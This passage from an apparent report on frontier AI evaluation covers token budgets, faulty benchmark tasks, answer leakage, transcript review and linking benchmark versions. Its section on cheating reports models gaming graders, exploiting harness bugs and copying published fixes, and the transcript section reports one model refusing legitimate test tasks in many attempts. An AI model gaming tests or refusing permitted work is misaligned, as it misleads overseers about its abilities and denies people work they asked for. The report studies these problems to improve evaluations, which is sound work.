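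McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points, a rate at which a tenfold increase would add less than one point. By that rule, scores on the capture-the-flag tasks were still rising for all ten models at 50 million tokens, as were scores on TerminalBench for all six models at 10 million.

A single attempt can determine whether the rule counts a curve as flat or rising. With 71 tasks and five attempts at each, one success is worth 0.28 points, and the curve counts as flat if the last doubling produces one new success but rising if it produces two. With 12 tasks there are only 60 attempts, and even if none of them succeeds during the last doubling, the true gain could be as high as 5 points at the usual 95% confidence level. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of new successes in the last doubling and how uncertain the gain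 is.

A flat curve is good evidence of a limit only if the harness works and the model is trying, because a model that refuses after 9,000 tokens also has a flat curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both had flat curves on "The Last Ones", but Sonnet 4.5's levelled off at a low level and Mythos Preview's at a high one.

UK AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. To find one, evaluators check whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. Newer models tend to keep improving at larger budgets, so a budget that was large enough for one generation may be too small for the next. Testing new models at the old budget as well lets evaluators compare them with older models.

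### The cost, and who could afford it

A large token budget need not be expensive. UK AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600.

Running a model on longer tasks costs more, but still far less than timing people on them. If a 320-hour task needs 480 million tokens, each attempt would cost about $580 at $1.20 per million tokens, the rate for the institute's most expensive run if it used its whole budget. Five attempts at each of 50 tasks would then cost about $144,000, compared with nearly $10 million to time two people on each task. A more expensive model could cost several times as much to run and still cost far less than timing people.

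Evaluators often choose the budget that minimises the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Irregular proposed this measure to judge whether an attack is worth the money. As the budget grows, the cost per success usually falls because more attempts succeed, then rises because failing attempts use more tokens.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and tokens cost $1 per million. Ten attempts succeed within 10 million tokens each, 25 within 20 million and 35 within 50 million. The cost per success is about $95 with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, $71 with 20 million and $111 with 50 million. AISI suggests using the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending, which makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost. But that budget is too small for ruling out a capability, because the model succeeded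 ten more times with 50 million tokens, and $111 per success would hardly put off a serious attacker.

Someone could reasonably object to the largest budgets because they measure what only a few people could afford. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 to get five Erdős solutions from GPT-6 Astra, and a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. We can learn little from such a score about what an ordinary user could do this year.

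Publishing the whole curve answers most of this objection. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the low end shows what people with few resources could do, and the high end what well-funded groups could do. An evaluator worried about lone criminals can look at the result at $50 an attempt, and one worried about governments can look at the largest budget tested. The expensive end also matters to people planning ahead, because token prices tend to fall.

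If evaluators can't afford the largest budget, they may have to estimate the result from cheaper runs. UK AISI is developing methods for this, but a simple trend line would fail on some of the most important tasks. No model finished "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million tokens, so the success rate would have been zero at every smaller budget. The number of steps completed would have been a better basis for the estimate.

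## Checking that failures and successes are real

A model with a large budget and good software can still fail a task because the task is broken. It can also pass a task without having the ability that evaluators want to measure. Both errors do the most harm on the hardest tasks, because a suite usually has few of them and evaluators use those results to set an upper bound on a strong model's ability.

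### The effective ceiling

If 10% of the tasks in a suite reject every correct solution, the highest possible score is about 90%, and a model that scores 88% has only two points left to gain. It has solved 88 of every 90 sound tasks, so its true failure rate is about 2% rather than 12%.

Faulty tasks also make up a growing share of a model's failures as the model improves. The table shows this for a suite of 100 tasks, ten of them faulty:

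| Sound tasks solved | Score | Failures | Share of failures on faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 55 | 18% |
| 80% | 72 | 28 | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5 | 14.5 | 69% |
| 98% | 88.2 | 11.8 | 85% |

A developer who cited the last model's failures as evidence of its limits would mostly be citing faults in the suite.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned up older benchmarks and found that, on most of them, bad questions or wrong labels had caused more than half of the models' errors. On one benchmark, the average number of errors fell from 56.2 to 9.9. On another it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so evaluators can't assume that a strong model's remaining failures come from flaws in the test. Almost every model still made some mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark.

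Harder subjects have the same problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, in which faults in the benchmarks caused 63% of the apparent errors the experts examined. Grading was the main problem on two of the six.

### What three audits found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs taken from public projects. A model is given a problem description and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any fault they reported.

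At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, not to the whole suite. But the broken tasks in that group alone make up about 82 of the 500, which puts the effective ceiling at roughly 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so models had only about three points left to gain instead of the apparent 19.

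OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

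This percentage is of the whole public set, but people reviewed only the flagged tasks, so it excludes any faults that the filter missed.

A model can score above 70% on a suite with 30% broken tasks, because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The best model had passed 587 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, or 80.3%. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers named overly lenient tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the passes were on tasks with other main faults. On those tasks, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original repair, or the engineers may have been too harsh.

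Epoch AI reviewed FrontierMath and released a second version in June 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350. The three audits are easier to compare when the faults are a share of the whole suite:

| Suite | How auditors chose the tasks | Faulty tasks | Share of whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|
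| SWE-bench Verified | o3 did not solve them consistently | at least 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | Automatic filter, then people and agents | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review of the benchmark, then people | 147 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting FrontierMath generally raised models' scores but barely changed their ranking. The faulty version was therefore still useful for comparing models, but it badly understated how much mathematics they could do.

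The size of the change is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from a consultancy, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it. The first score corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. If the model had then solved all 12 corrected problems and lost no points from the seven removals, it would have reached 29 of 41, or 71%. So the corrections could explain nearly the whole increase, but only if almost every corrected problem had been a false failure. The two scores also come from different reports, so different test settings may explain part of the gap.

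None of these suites is nearly clean enough to measure a 99% time horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR, who estimated that this would take about 300 varied tasks per band of task length, thinks the measurement can tolerate faults in far fewer than 1% of them. That allows one or two faulty tasks per band. To confirm a fault rate that low, evaluators would have to check practically every task. A spot check wouldn't be enough, because finding no faults in 50 randomly chosen tasks is still compatible with a fault rate of nearly 6%.

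### Why harder tasks are harder to check

Independently checking a FrontierMath problem can take as long as solving it, which takes a researcher in the right field several hours for a typical problem and days for the hardest. Reviewers who can't spend that long will miss errors. According to Digital Applied, early human reviews of FrontierMath suggested that about 5% of problems needed correcting, but Epoch AI eventually changed about eight times that share. Three experts had also reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. A low reported error rate may therefore mean only that the reviewers didn't check very thoroughly.

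AI models can help with the checking. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though people had not finished checking them. When a strong model's answer differs from the answer key, the key is worth checking, especially if several unrelated models give the same answer. People should still make the final decision, because models also share mistakes and are least helpful with tasks far beyond their ability, which are the ones that provide headroom.

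The best way to check a task depends on what kind of result it asks for:

- **Independent solutions** by a second expert suit tasks with a single answer. They catch both wrong keys and ambiguous wording, but they roughly double the expert time for each task, and two experts can still make the same mistake.
- **Formal proofs** suit mathematics, though people still have to check the formal statement of each problem. Epoch AI warned that errors might remain in the statements for FrontierMath Erdős because its staff aren't experts in Lean.
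- **Automatic tests** suit software and are cheap to run. Before using them, evaluators should try them on a second correct solution that works differently from the first, and on several solutions with deliberate mistakes. The tests should accept the former and reject the latter. Many SWE-bench tests would probably have failed this check, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular repair.
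- **Expert panels** suit proofs in ordinary language, research plans and other work with no fixed answer. In the second batch of First Proof, referees could call a solution flawless, publishable with minor or major revisions, or unacceptable, as Harvard FAS reports. Panels can recognise a good solution that nobody expected, but they are slow and their members disagree.

For long safety-relevant tasks, it makes sense to use tests to check the parts with a definite result and reserve expert review for the few attempts that would change a decision.

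### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

False successes inflate scores. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, divides cheating in evaluations into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model accesses information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get a high score without really doing the task.

Cheating made one of METR's evaluations almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. The model's 50% time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

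| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The choice of figure also changes the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be far ahead of both.

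Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, although it may just have found cheating easier. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating can make the model look too capable, because it may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't otherwise solve. Excluding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

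METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on OpenAI's own measurements.

The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Evaluators should still keep a record of the original attempts. A model that breaks out of a programming test hasn't shown that it can do the programming, but it may have shown skill at attacking computer systems, which another part of the evaluation should count.

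### Leaked and published answers

A model may also have learned the answers in training. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the project's later release notes.

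OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task in some cases. This shows that they had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks indicate roughly how large the effect could be, since they are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six points the best score had gained in the previous six months.

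Models can also look up answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying published solutions. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own competing model. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to these fixes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

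If both figures come from the same runs, the model retrieved the answers to about 55 points' worth of tasks but lost only 14 points when it no longer could. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Counting every copied answer as a failure would have greatly understated the model's ability, and accepting them all would have overstated it. Even the 73% may include answers the model remembered from training.

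OpenAI recommends protecting published tasks with a password and adding canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers find the tasks in their training data and remove them. Canary strings work only if developers search for them. Keeping the tasks private is safer, although Akhtar and colleagues found no visible effect of private test sets on saturation in their small sample.

Evaluators can also look for a gap between a model's results on old tasks and its results on equally hard ones written after its training data ends. They can include a few unscored tasks that nobody could pass without inside knowledge, since a pass would be a warning that the model has seen the answers.

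### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the model's messages, the commands it ran and the results. Reading it is usually the only way to find out why an attempt failed. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on its capture-the-flag tasks. Staff first read some of the failures, then measured features such as length and tool use across all the transcripts, and finally searched for specific problems.

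One model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

Reading a few transcripts at random is a poor way to find rare problems. If a model cheats in 1% of its attempts, someone who reads 50 transcripts has a 61% chance of seeing no cheating, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing any. CAISI therefore has AI models score transcripts against a list of the known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with a category for anything else. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. This prevents false accusations, but it doesn't reveal what the AI reviewers missed. To estimate that, people also need to read a random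 sample of the transcripts that the AI reviewers marked as clean.

A sensible order of work is:

1. Before seeing any results, write down what makes a task faulty, what counts as cheating, who decides, and what happens in each case. The people who decide should not know which model made the attempt or whether their decision would move it across a threshold.
2. Read the failures on the hardest tasks. Look for broken tests, refusals, missing files and attempts that ended while the model was still making progress. If the evaluation is meant to rule out a danger, these are the errors most likely to make a dangerous model look safe.
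3. Read the surprising successes, such as a pass on a task far longer than the model usually manages, or one that took very few steps.
4. Use AI reviewers on the remaining transcripts, and have people check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged ones.
5. Fix each faulty task and run every model on it again. If nobody can fix it, drop it for every model. Fixing is better at the top of the suite, where replacements are expensive.
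6. Publish the original and corrected scores, with the number of tasks changed and the result under each treatment of cheating. CAISI also encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed the transcripts.

Evaluators who check failures but not successes will tend to overestimate the model. Suppose it passes 80 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that 12 of the 20 failures were on faulty tasks. Dropping those tasks raises the score to 80 out of 88, or 91%. If five of the passes were false, the correct score is 75 out of 88, or 85%.

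Dropping tasks also makes the scores from before and after an audit harder to compare. In the physics audit, the researchers removed faulty questions from four of the six benchmarks, so the two scores for each of those benchmarks came from different sets of questions. Evaluators can avoid this problem by also publishing the uncorrected score on the remaining tasks.

If the original and corrected scores fall on opposite sides of a capability threshold, the developer shouldn't claim to have ruled out the capability until someone has repaired the disputed tasks and rerun them.

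## Keeping an evaluation usable from one model generation to the next

Evaluators change a suite whenever they repair a faulty task or add a harder one. They then need a way to tell whether a new model is more capable than the last one or just took an easier test. They also have to decide how much of the old suite to keep.

### Extend, refresh, replace or retire

When a suite is running out of headroom, evaluators can extend it with harder tasks, refresh it by swapping old tasks for new ones of similar difficulty, replace it with a suite that measures something else, or retire it, meaning they stop using it for decisions.

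| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | The suite measures the right ability, but strong models pass most of it | Harder tasks take a long time to write and check |
| Refresh | Answers have leaked, or the tasks are out of date | Adds little or no headroom |
| Replace | Models have mastered the ability, or another one matters more | Old scores are hard to compare with new ones |
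| Retire | Too many tasks are faulty, or no result would change a decision | Leaves a gap if no other test is ready |

If evaluators merely refresh a saturated suite, the new version will be saturated too. Tasks whose answers have leaked will keep inflating scores if evaluators extend the suite without replacing them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suggests a way to put off the choice. When people worried that Claude Mythos Preview had outgrown METR's tasks, he replied that it had done so only at the 50% success rate, and that the same tasks had plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%.

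Requiring an 80% success rate does keep the tasks usable for a while longer. Naam puts the model's 80% time horizon at four hours. If METR's tasks give reliable readings up to 16 hours, that horizon could double twice before reaching the limit, which would take eight months at a four-month doubling time. But evaluators who want to rule out even occasional success on a week-long attack would still need longer tasks. Marcus himself objects that tasks of a day or two leave out software projects that last months or years.

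### METR's January 2026 extension

METR's suite shows how hard it is to extend a test quickly enough. METR released version 1.1 on 29 January 2026, ten months after the original. The new version removed 15 of the 170 original tasks, changed 53 and added 73, for a total of 228. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

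All 73 additions came from HCAST, the collection that had already supplied many of METR's tasks. They had passed METR's quality checks too late for the first version. The suite now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but fewer of them came with measured human times than in the first version.

The extension made measurements of strong models more precise but added little headroom. On 20 February, three weeks after releasing it, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results. Cotra reports that the model could already solve most of the longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR acknowledged in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February that the suite was nearly saturated again.

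Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical accident. METR posted its notice about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May but did not release its update with longer tasks until 20 November. For more than six months, the best-known measure of AI agents' progress was unreliable for the strongest models. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would have tripled in that period.

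### Why the old and new horizons differ

METR places every task on the same scale, the time it takes a skilled person, so changing the tasks should make little difference to a model's horizon. But the new estimates, though mostly within the old margins of error, moved in opposite directions for weak and strong models:

| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 | Horizon in version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
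| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's in the first version and 59 times as long in the second. Comparing GPT-4's horizon from the first version with GPT-5's from the second would give a ratio of 25, which matches neither version's result.

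METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it added them without rigid selection criteria. Two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so measuring difficulty by human time alone doesn't keep the scale fixed.

METR reran older models to get comparable figures, but only 14 of the 33 that had a horizon in the first version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR had tested two models on the new tasks before the developer withdrew those models, which is a good reason to run old models on new tasks as soon as the tasks are ready.

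METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and joined them to the new ones. Since 2019, horizons doubled every 196 days in either version. But the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days in the old version and 131 days in the new one. A long series can therefore look stable even when a change of tasks has altered the recent trend, which matters most for planning.

METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 with Inspect. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both programs. The differences almost disappeared, and o3's horizons were 116 and 119 minutes. METR could therefore attribute most of the revisions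 to the new tasks and to chance. Without these extra runs, it couldn't have separated the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks.

METR keeps both versions on its results page and logs its corrections. On 3 March, for example, it fixed a mistake in the statistical analysis that had affected its measurements, including those in the table above. Evaluators should report which versions of the tasks, harness and analysis produced each score, since changing any of them can change the result.

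### The November 2026 update

The week-long horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal relays come from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks. Its title still says that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

Newsroom America describes the human times for the longer tasks as estimates. A consistent error in estimates like these could create a false trend. Suppose horizons really double every four months, so they grow fourfold in eight months. If the earlier model's horizon comes from correctly timed tasks and the later one's from tasks whose estimated times are twice the true times, growth will appear eightfold, and the doubling time will seem to be less than three months.

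METR also included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations, because a program can't check much of what AI researchers do. Accounts of the evaluation-design results are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar". Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so the main disagreement is about whether the best models now just pass it or just miss it. Either way, a test on which models improved that much in a year may not have much headroom left.

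Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on tasks like these will remain hard to establish. One reason is that graders' standards can change. Someone who has spent a year reading better and better AI-written designs may become stricter without noticing. Evaluators can check for this by mixing some old answers, unlabelled, with the new ones. If graders gave an old design six out of ten last year and give it four now, their standards have probably risen, and a new design that scores six now is better than one that scored six last year.

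### Joining two versions of a suite

Suppose evaluators run the same two models on the old and new versions of a suite. The weaker model scores 60% on the old version and 10% on the new one. The stronger model scores 90% and 40%. To put the scores on one scale, evaluators can convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

| | Old version | New version | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
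| Weaker model | 0.405 | −2.197 | 2.60 |
| Stronger model | 2.197 | −0.405 | 2.60 |
| Gap between models | 1.79 | 1.79 | |

In log-odds, the gap between the two models is the same on both versions, and the new version is 2.60 harder for each model. Evaluators can therefore add 2.60 to the log-odds of any result on the new version to put it on the old scale. If a third model scores 70% on the new version, its log-odds are 0.85 there and 3.45 on the old scale, which corresponds to a score of 97%. Evaluators get that figure without running the third model on the old version, where it would have beaten the stronger of the first two by only seven points, compared with 30 on the new version.

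The calculation assumes that both versions measure the same ability. A new version could easily break this assumption by changing the mix of tasks. OpenAI reports that its own research agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. A suite with equal numbers of both would give a score of 52%. If a new version had three coding tasks for every monitoring task, the same agents would score about 39%. Evaluators would conclude that the new version was harder in general, but a model that was good at this kind of coding might score higher on it.

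Converting average scores between versions also assumes that log-odds rise at the same rate with ability on both. This can fail if one version has a much wider range of difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are three units easier than a model's ability and half are three units harder. The model scores 50%. If its ability rises by one unit, its score rises only to 55%, a gain of 0.2 in log-odds. On a suite where every task matched the model's original ability, the same improvement would raise the score to 73%, a gain of 1 in log-odds. Evaluators can avoid this problem by estimating each task's difficulty separately and fitting all the results together, instead of converting the averages.

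Faulty tasks also distort the link between versions. Suppose two models score 60% and 90% on the old version, but 5% of its tasks reject every correct answer. The models then solved 63% and 95% of the sound tasks, and the gap between them is 2.35 in log-odds rather than 1.79. If the weaker model scores 10% on a new version without faulty tasks, the stronger would score 54% rather than 40%. Evaluators might think the new version measured a different ability, when the discrepancy came only from the old version's faulty tasks.

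Even if all the assumptions hold, the link is uncertain. With 100 tasks in each version and one attempt at each, the estimate of 2.60 has a standard error of about 0.28 if the four scores are independent, which gives a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 3.1. On a success curve as shallow as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, an error of half a unit changes a time horizon by a factor of about 2.5. That is equivalent to five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

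The link between scores on the old and new versions is far less certain when scores are near the ceiling. If a model scores 90% on 100 tasks, the standard error of its log-odds is 0.33, but at 99% it is 1.0. Evaluators should therefore link the two versions while the best models still fail a fair number of the old tasks and can already do some of the new ones. If they wait until the old version is saturated, they have to rely on weaker models, which may score zero on the new one.

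METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspected cheating. At that rate, rerunning 14 models one after another would take at least 14 to 28 weeks. A team without that much time should rerun only several models with middling scores on both versions, preferably from different developers. It needs at least three, because a straight line always fits the results of two models exactly.

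### Anchor tasks

Exam boards can't ask last year's students to take this year's exam, so they put some of the same questions in both exams and use them to compare the two groups. Evaluators can do the same with anchor tasks, which appear in both the old and new versions of an evaluation. Anchor tasks are most useful when older models are no longer available to test on the new version.

METR's first extension left 115 tasks that could serve as anchors, about half of the new suite. METR didn't change 102 of them. The other 13 were among the 53 tasks it changed, but only their estimates of human time were new, so the agents' work stayed the same.

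Anchors should cover a wide range of difficulty and resemble the rest of the suite. If evaluators keep only the easiest tasks, strong models will pass nearly all of them, which makes estimates of their ability less precise. With 115 independent anchor tasks, the standard error of a model's log-odds of passing is 0.19 if it passes half of them and 0.43 if it passes 95%. Some of the hardest tasks in each version therefore have to become anchors in the next, even if evaluators would rather keep them secret or replace them.

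Evaluators also have to keep an anchor's instructions, tools, token budget and grading the same. If they find a fault in an anchor, they should repair it and stop using it as an anchor until they have rerun some older models on the repaired version.

A leaked anchor is worse than a leaked ordinary task because it can also distort the scores of later models. Suppose a model would pass 60% of the anchors and 10% of the new tasks without having seen any answers. If it has learned some of the anchor answers and passes 80% of the anchors, evaluators will conclude that the new tasks are 3.58 logits harder than the anchors, instead of 2.60. They will then overstate the ability of every later model by about one logit, even if those models have never seen the answers. Results from several developers' models make this mistake easier to spot, though all of those models may have seen a solution that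 was made public.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) extends the idea of linking from two versions of one suite to many different benchmarks. Epoch AI applies the curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks and gives each one a slope, *a*, as well as a difficulty. The expected score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. No model has to take every benchmark, as long as enough models have taken some of the same ones. An early model may have scores only on benchmarks that are now saturated, and the latest may have scores only on new ones. A model released between them can connect the two if it took both kinds. Each benchmark has its own slope, so log-odds can rise at different rates on different benchmarks, which the simple link between two versions didn't allow.

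The index can therefore continue after any one benchmark saturates, as long as harder ones are added. It is also a useful check on a surprising result at the top of a single suite. Claude Mythos Preview looked like a dramatic advance on METR's chart, but Marcus points to a graph by Naam in which the model was not far off the existing ECI trend.

Like an Elo rating, the index has no natural zero, so a score of 160 doesn't correspond to any particular ability, such as breaking into a hospital's network. If a safety policy used such a score as its threshold, a model could cross it just because new benchmarks had changed the fit.

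The index also combines many skills in one number. A model could gain ten points mainly by improving at mathematics and programming while its knowledge of virology stayed the same. Another could gain a dangerous skill in a field that few of the benchmarks cover, and its score might hardly change.

People sometimes convert the index into time horizons to make it easier to interpret. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He also cites a chart in which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

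The conversion assumes that the old relationship still holds for models stronger than those METR has measured reliably. Naam compares the predicted horizons with the results that OpenAI's and Google's own staff get from AI agents. He calculates that the agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the index are 33 and 41 times longer. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points. Some of the gap comes from how METR defines task length, since someone who already knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Adjusting for this would still leave a gap of at least threefold at OpenAI.

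Trends in an index depend on which models it includes. Infobae reports that when Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, it said progress on its internal index had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR later calculated 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

If an index included tasks that experts had placed at a danger threshold, evaluators could use a model's overall ability to estimate its chance of passing those tasks. They would still need to run the model on the tasks to confirm the estimate, so the index is more useful for predicting when to prepare than for ruling out a danger.

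### Regular refreshes and hidden reserves

Some benchmarks change on a schedule. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects new problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. Evaluators can then test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. This protects against memorised answers, but new contest problems are not necessarily harder than old ones, so strong models can still reach the maximum score.

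Frequent refreshes also make long-term comparisons less certain. If evaluators refresh a suite every six months and link each version only to the one before, they will make six links in three years. With an independent standard error of 0.28 for each link, the total error is 0.28 × √6, or about 0.69. A model estimated to score 50% on the original version could have a true score anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Linking every new version directly to a fixed set of private anchors, or to a few old models that remain available, prevents the errors from building up.

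A reserve of hidden tasks makes an evaluation easier to refresh. Evaluators can write 200 tasks together, choose 100 at random for the suite and keep the others secret, so the two halves should differ in difficulty only by chance. If a later model scores 70% on the suite and 50% on the reserve, the gap is nearly three standard errors. That is good evidence that the gap isn't due to chance alone, and the most likely explanation is that answers to the used tasks have leaked.

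A reserve adds headroom only if its tasks are harder than those in the suite. METR's 73 additions worked partly like a reserve, because most of the writing was already done, but too few were beyond the strongest models. It is better to write tasks for the next generation of models at the same time as those for the current one, and to start using the harder set when a model passes an agreed score.

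Testing a model that runs on someone else's computers can expose the hidden tasks, because they have to be sent to those computers. METR requires companies that run open models for it not to retain any data from its private tasks. Evaluators can reduce the risk further by testing most of the reserve tasks only on people and running a small sample on current models to check that the reserve is hard enough. Reserve tasks can also go out of date before they are used. A task based on a secret software flaw is no longer a good test once someone has published the flaw, and a programming task may stop working when the tools it depends on change.

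Evaluators can calculate when to start writing. If a new version takes *T* months to build and the time horizon doubles every *D* months, they should start before the best model's horizon reaches

*L* / 2^(*T*/*D*),

where *L* is the longest task length at which the current suite gives reliable results. METR said in January 2026 that it was working on evaluations for very strong models, and it published them about ten months later. With *T* at ten months, *D* at four and *L* at 16 hours, a team would need to start when the best model's horizon was about 2 hours 50 minutes.

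GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached that point in November 2025 according to the figures available at the time, but according to the revised figures, GPT-5 had already passed it in August. This three-month gap is a reason to leave a wide margin, since a team may not find out that its old suite underestimated the strongest models until it runs the new one.

### Deciding in advance when to retire a suite

If a developer chooses when to retire a suite after seeing the results, it can drop a test that makes its model look weak or dangerous. It can also keep one that makes the model look safe. A written rule makes both harder. It might require evaluators to stop using a suite for a decision if any of the following happens:

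- The best score comes within five points of the effective ceiling.
- An audit finds that more than a fifth of the best model's failures are on faulty tasks.
- Models do clearly better on published tasks than on equally hard private ones.
- No score that the next model could plausibly get would change the decision.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but a suite for ruling out a severe danger needs stricter ones. The rule should also state who checks the conditions and how often, because it takes an audit to find out whether more than a fifth of the failures are on faulty tasks.

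When OpenAI withdrew from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best score was far below 100% but within about three points of the effective ceiling. Such a rule would therefore have applied only if it were based on the effective ceiling.

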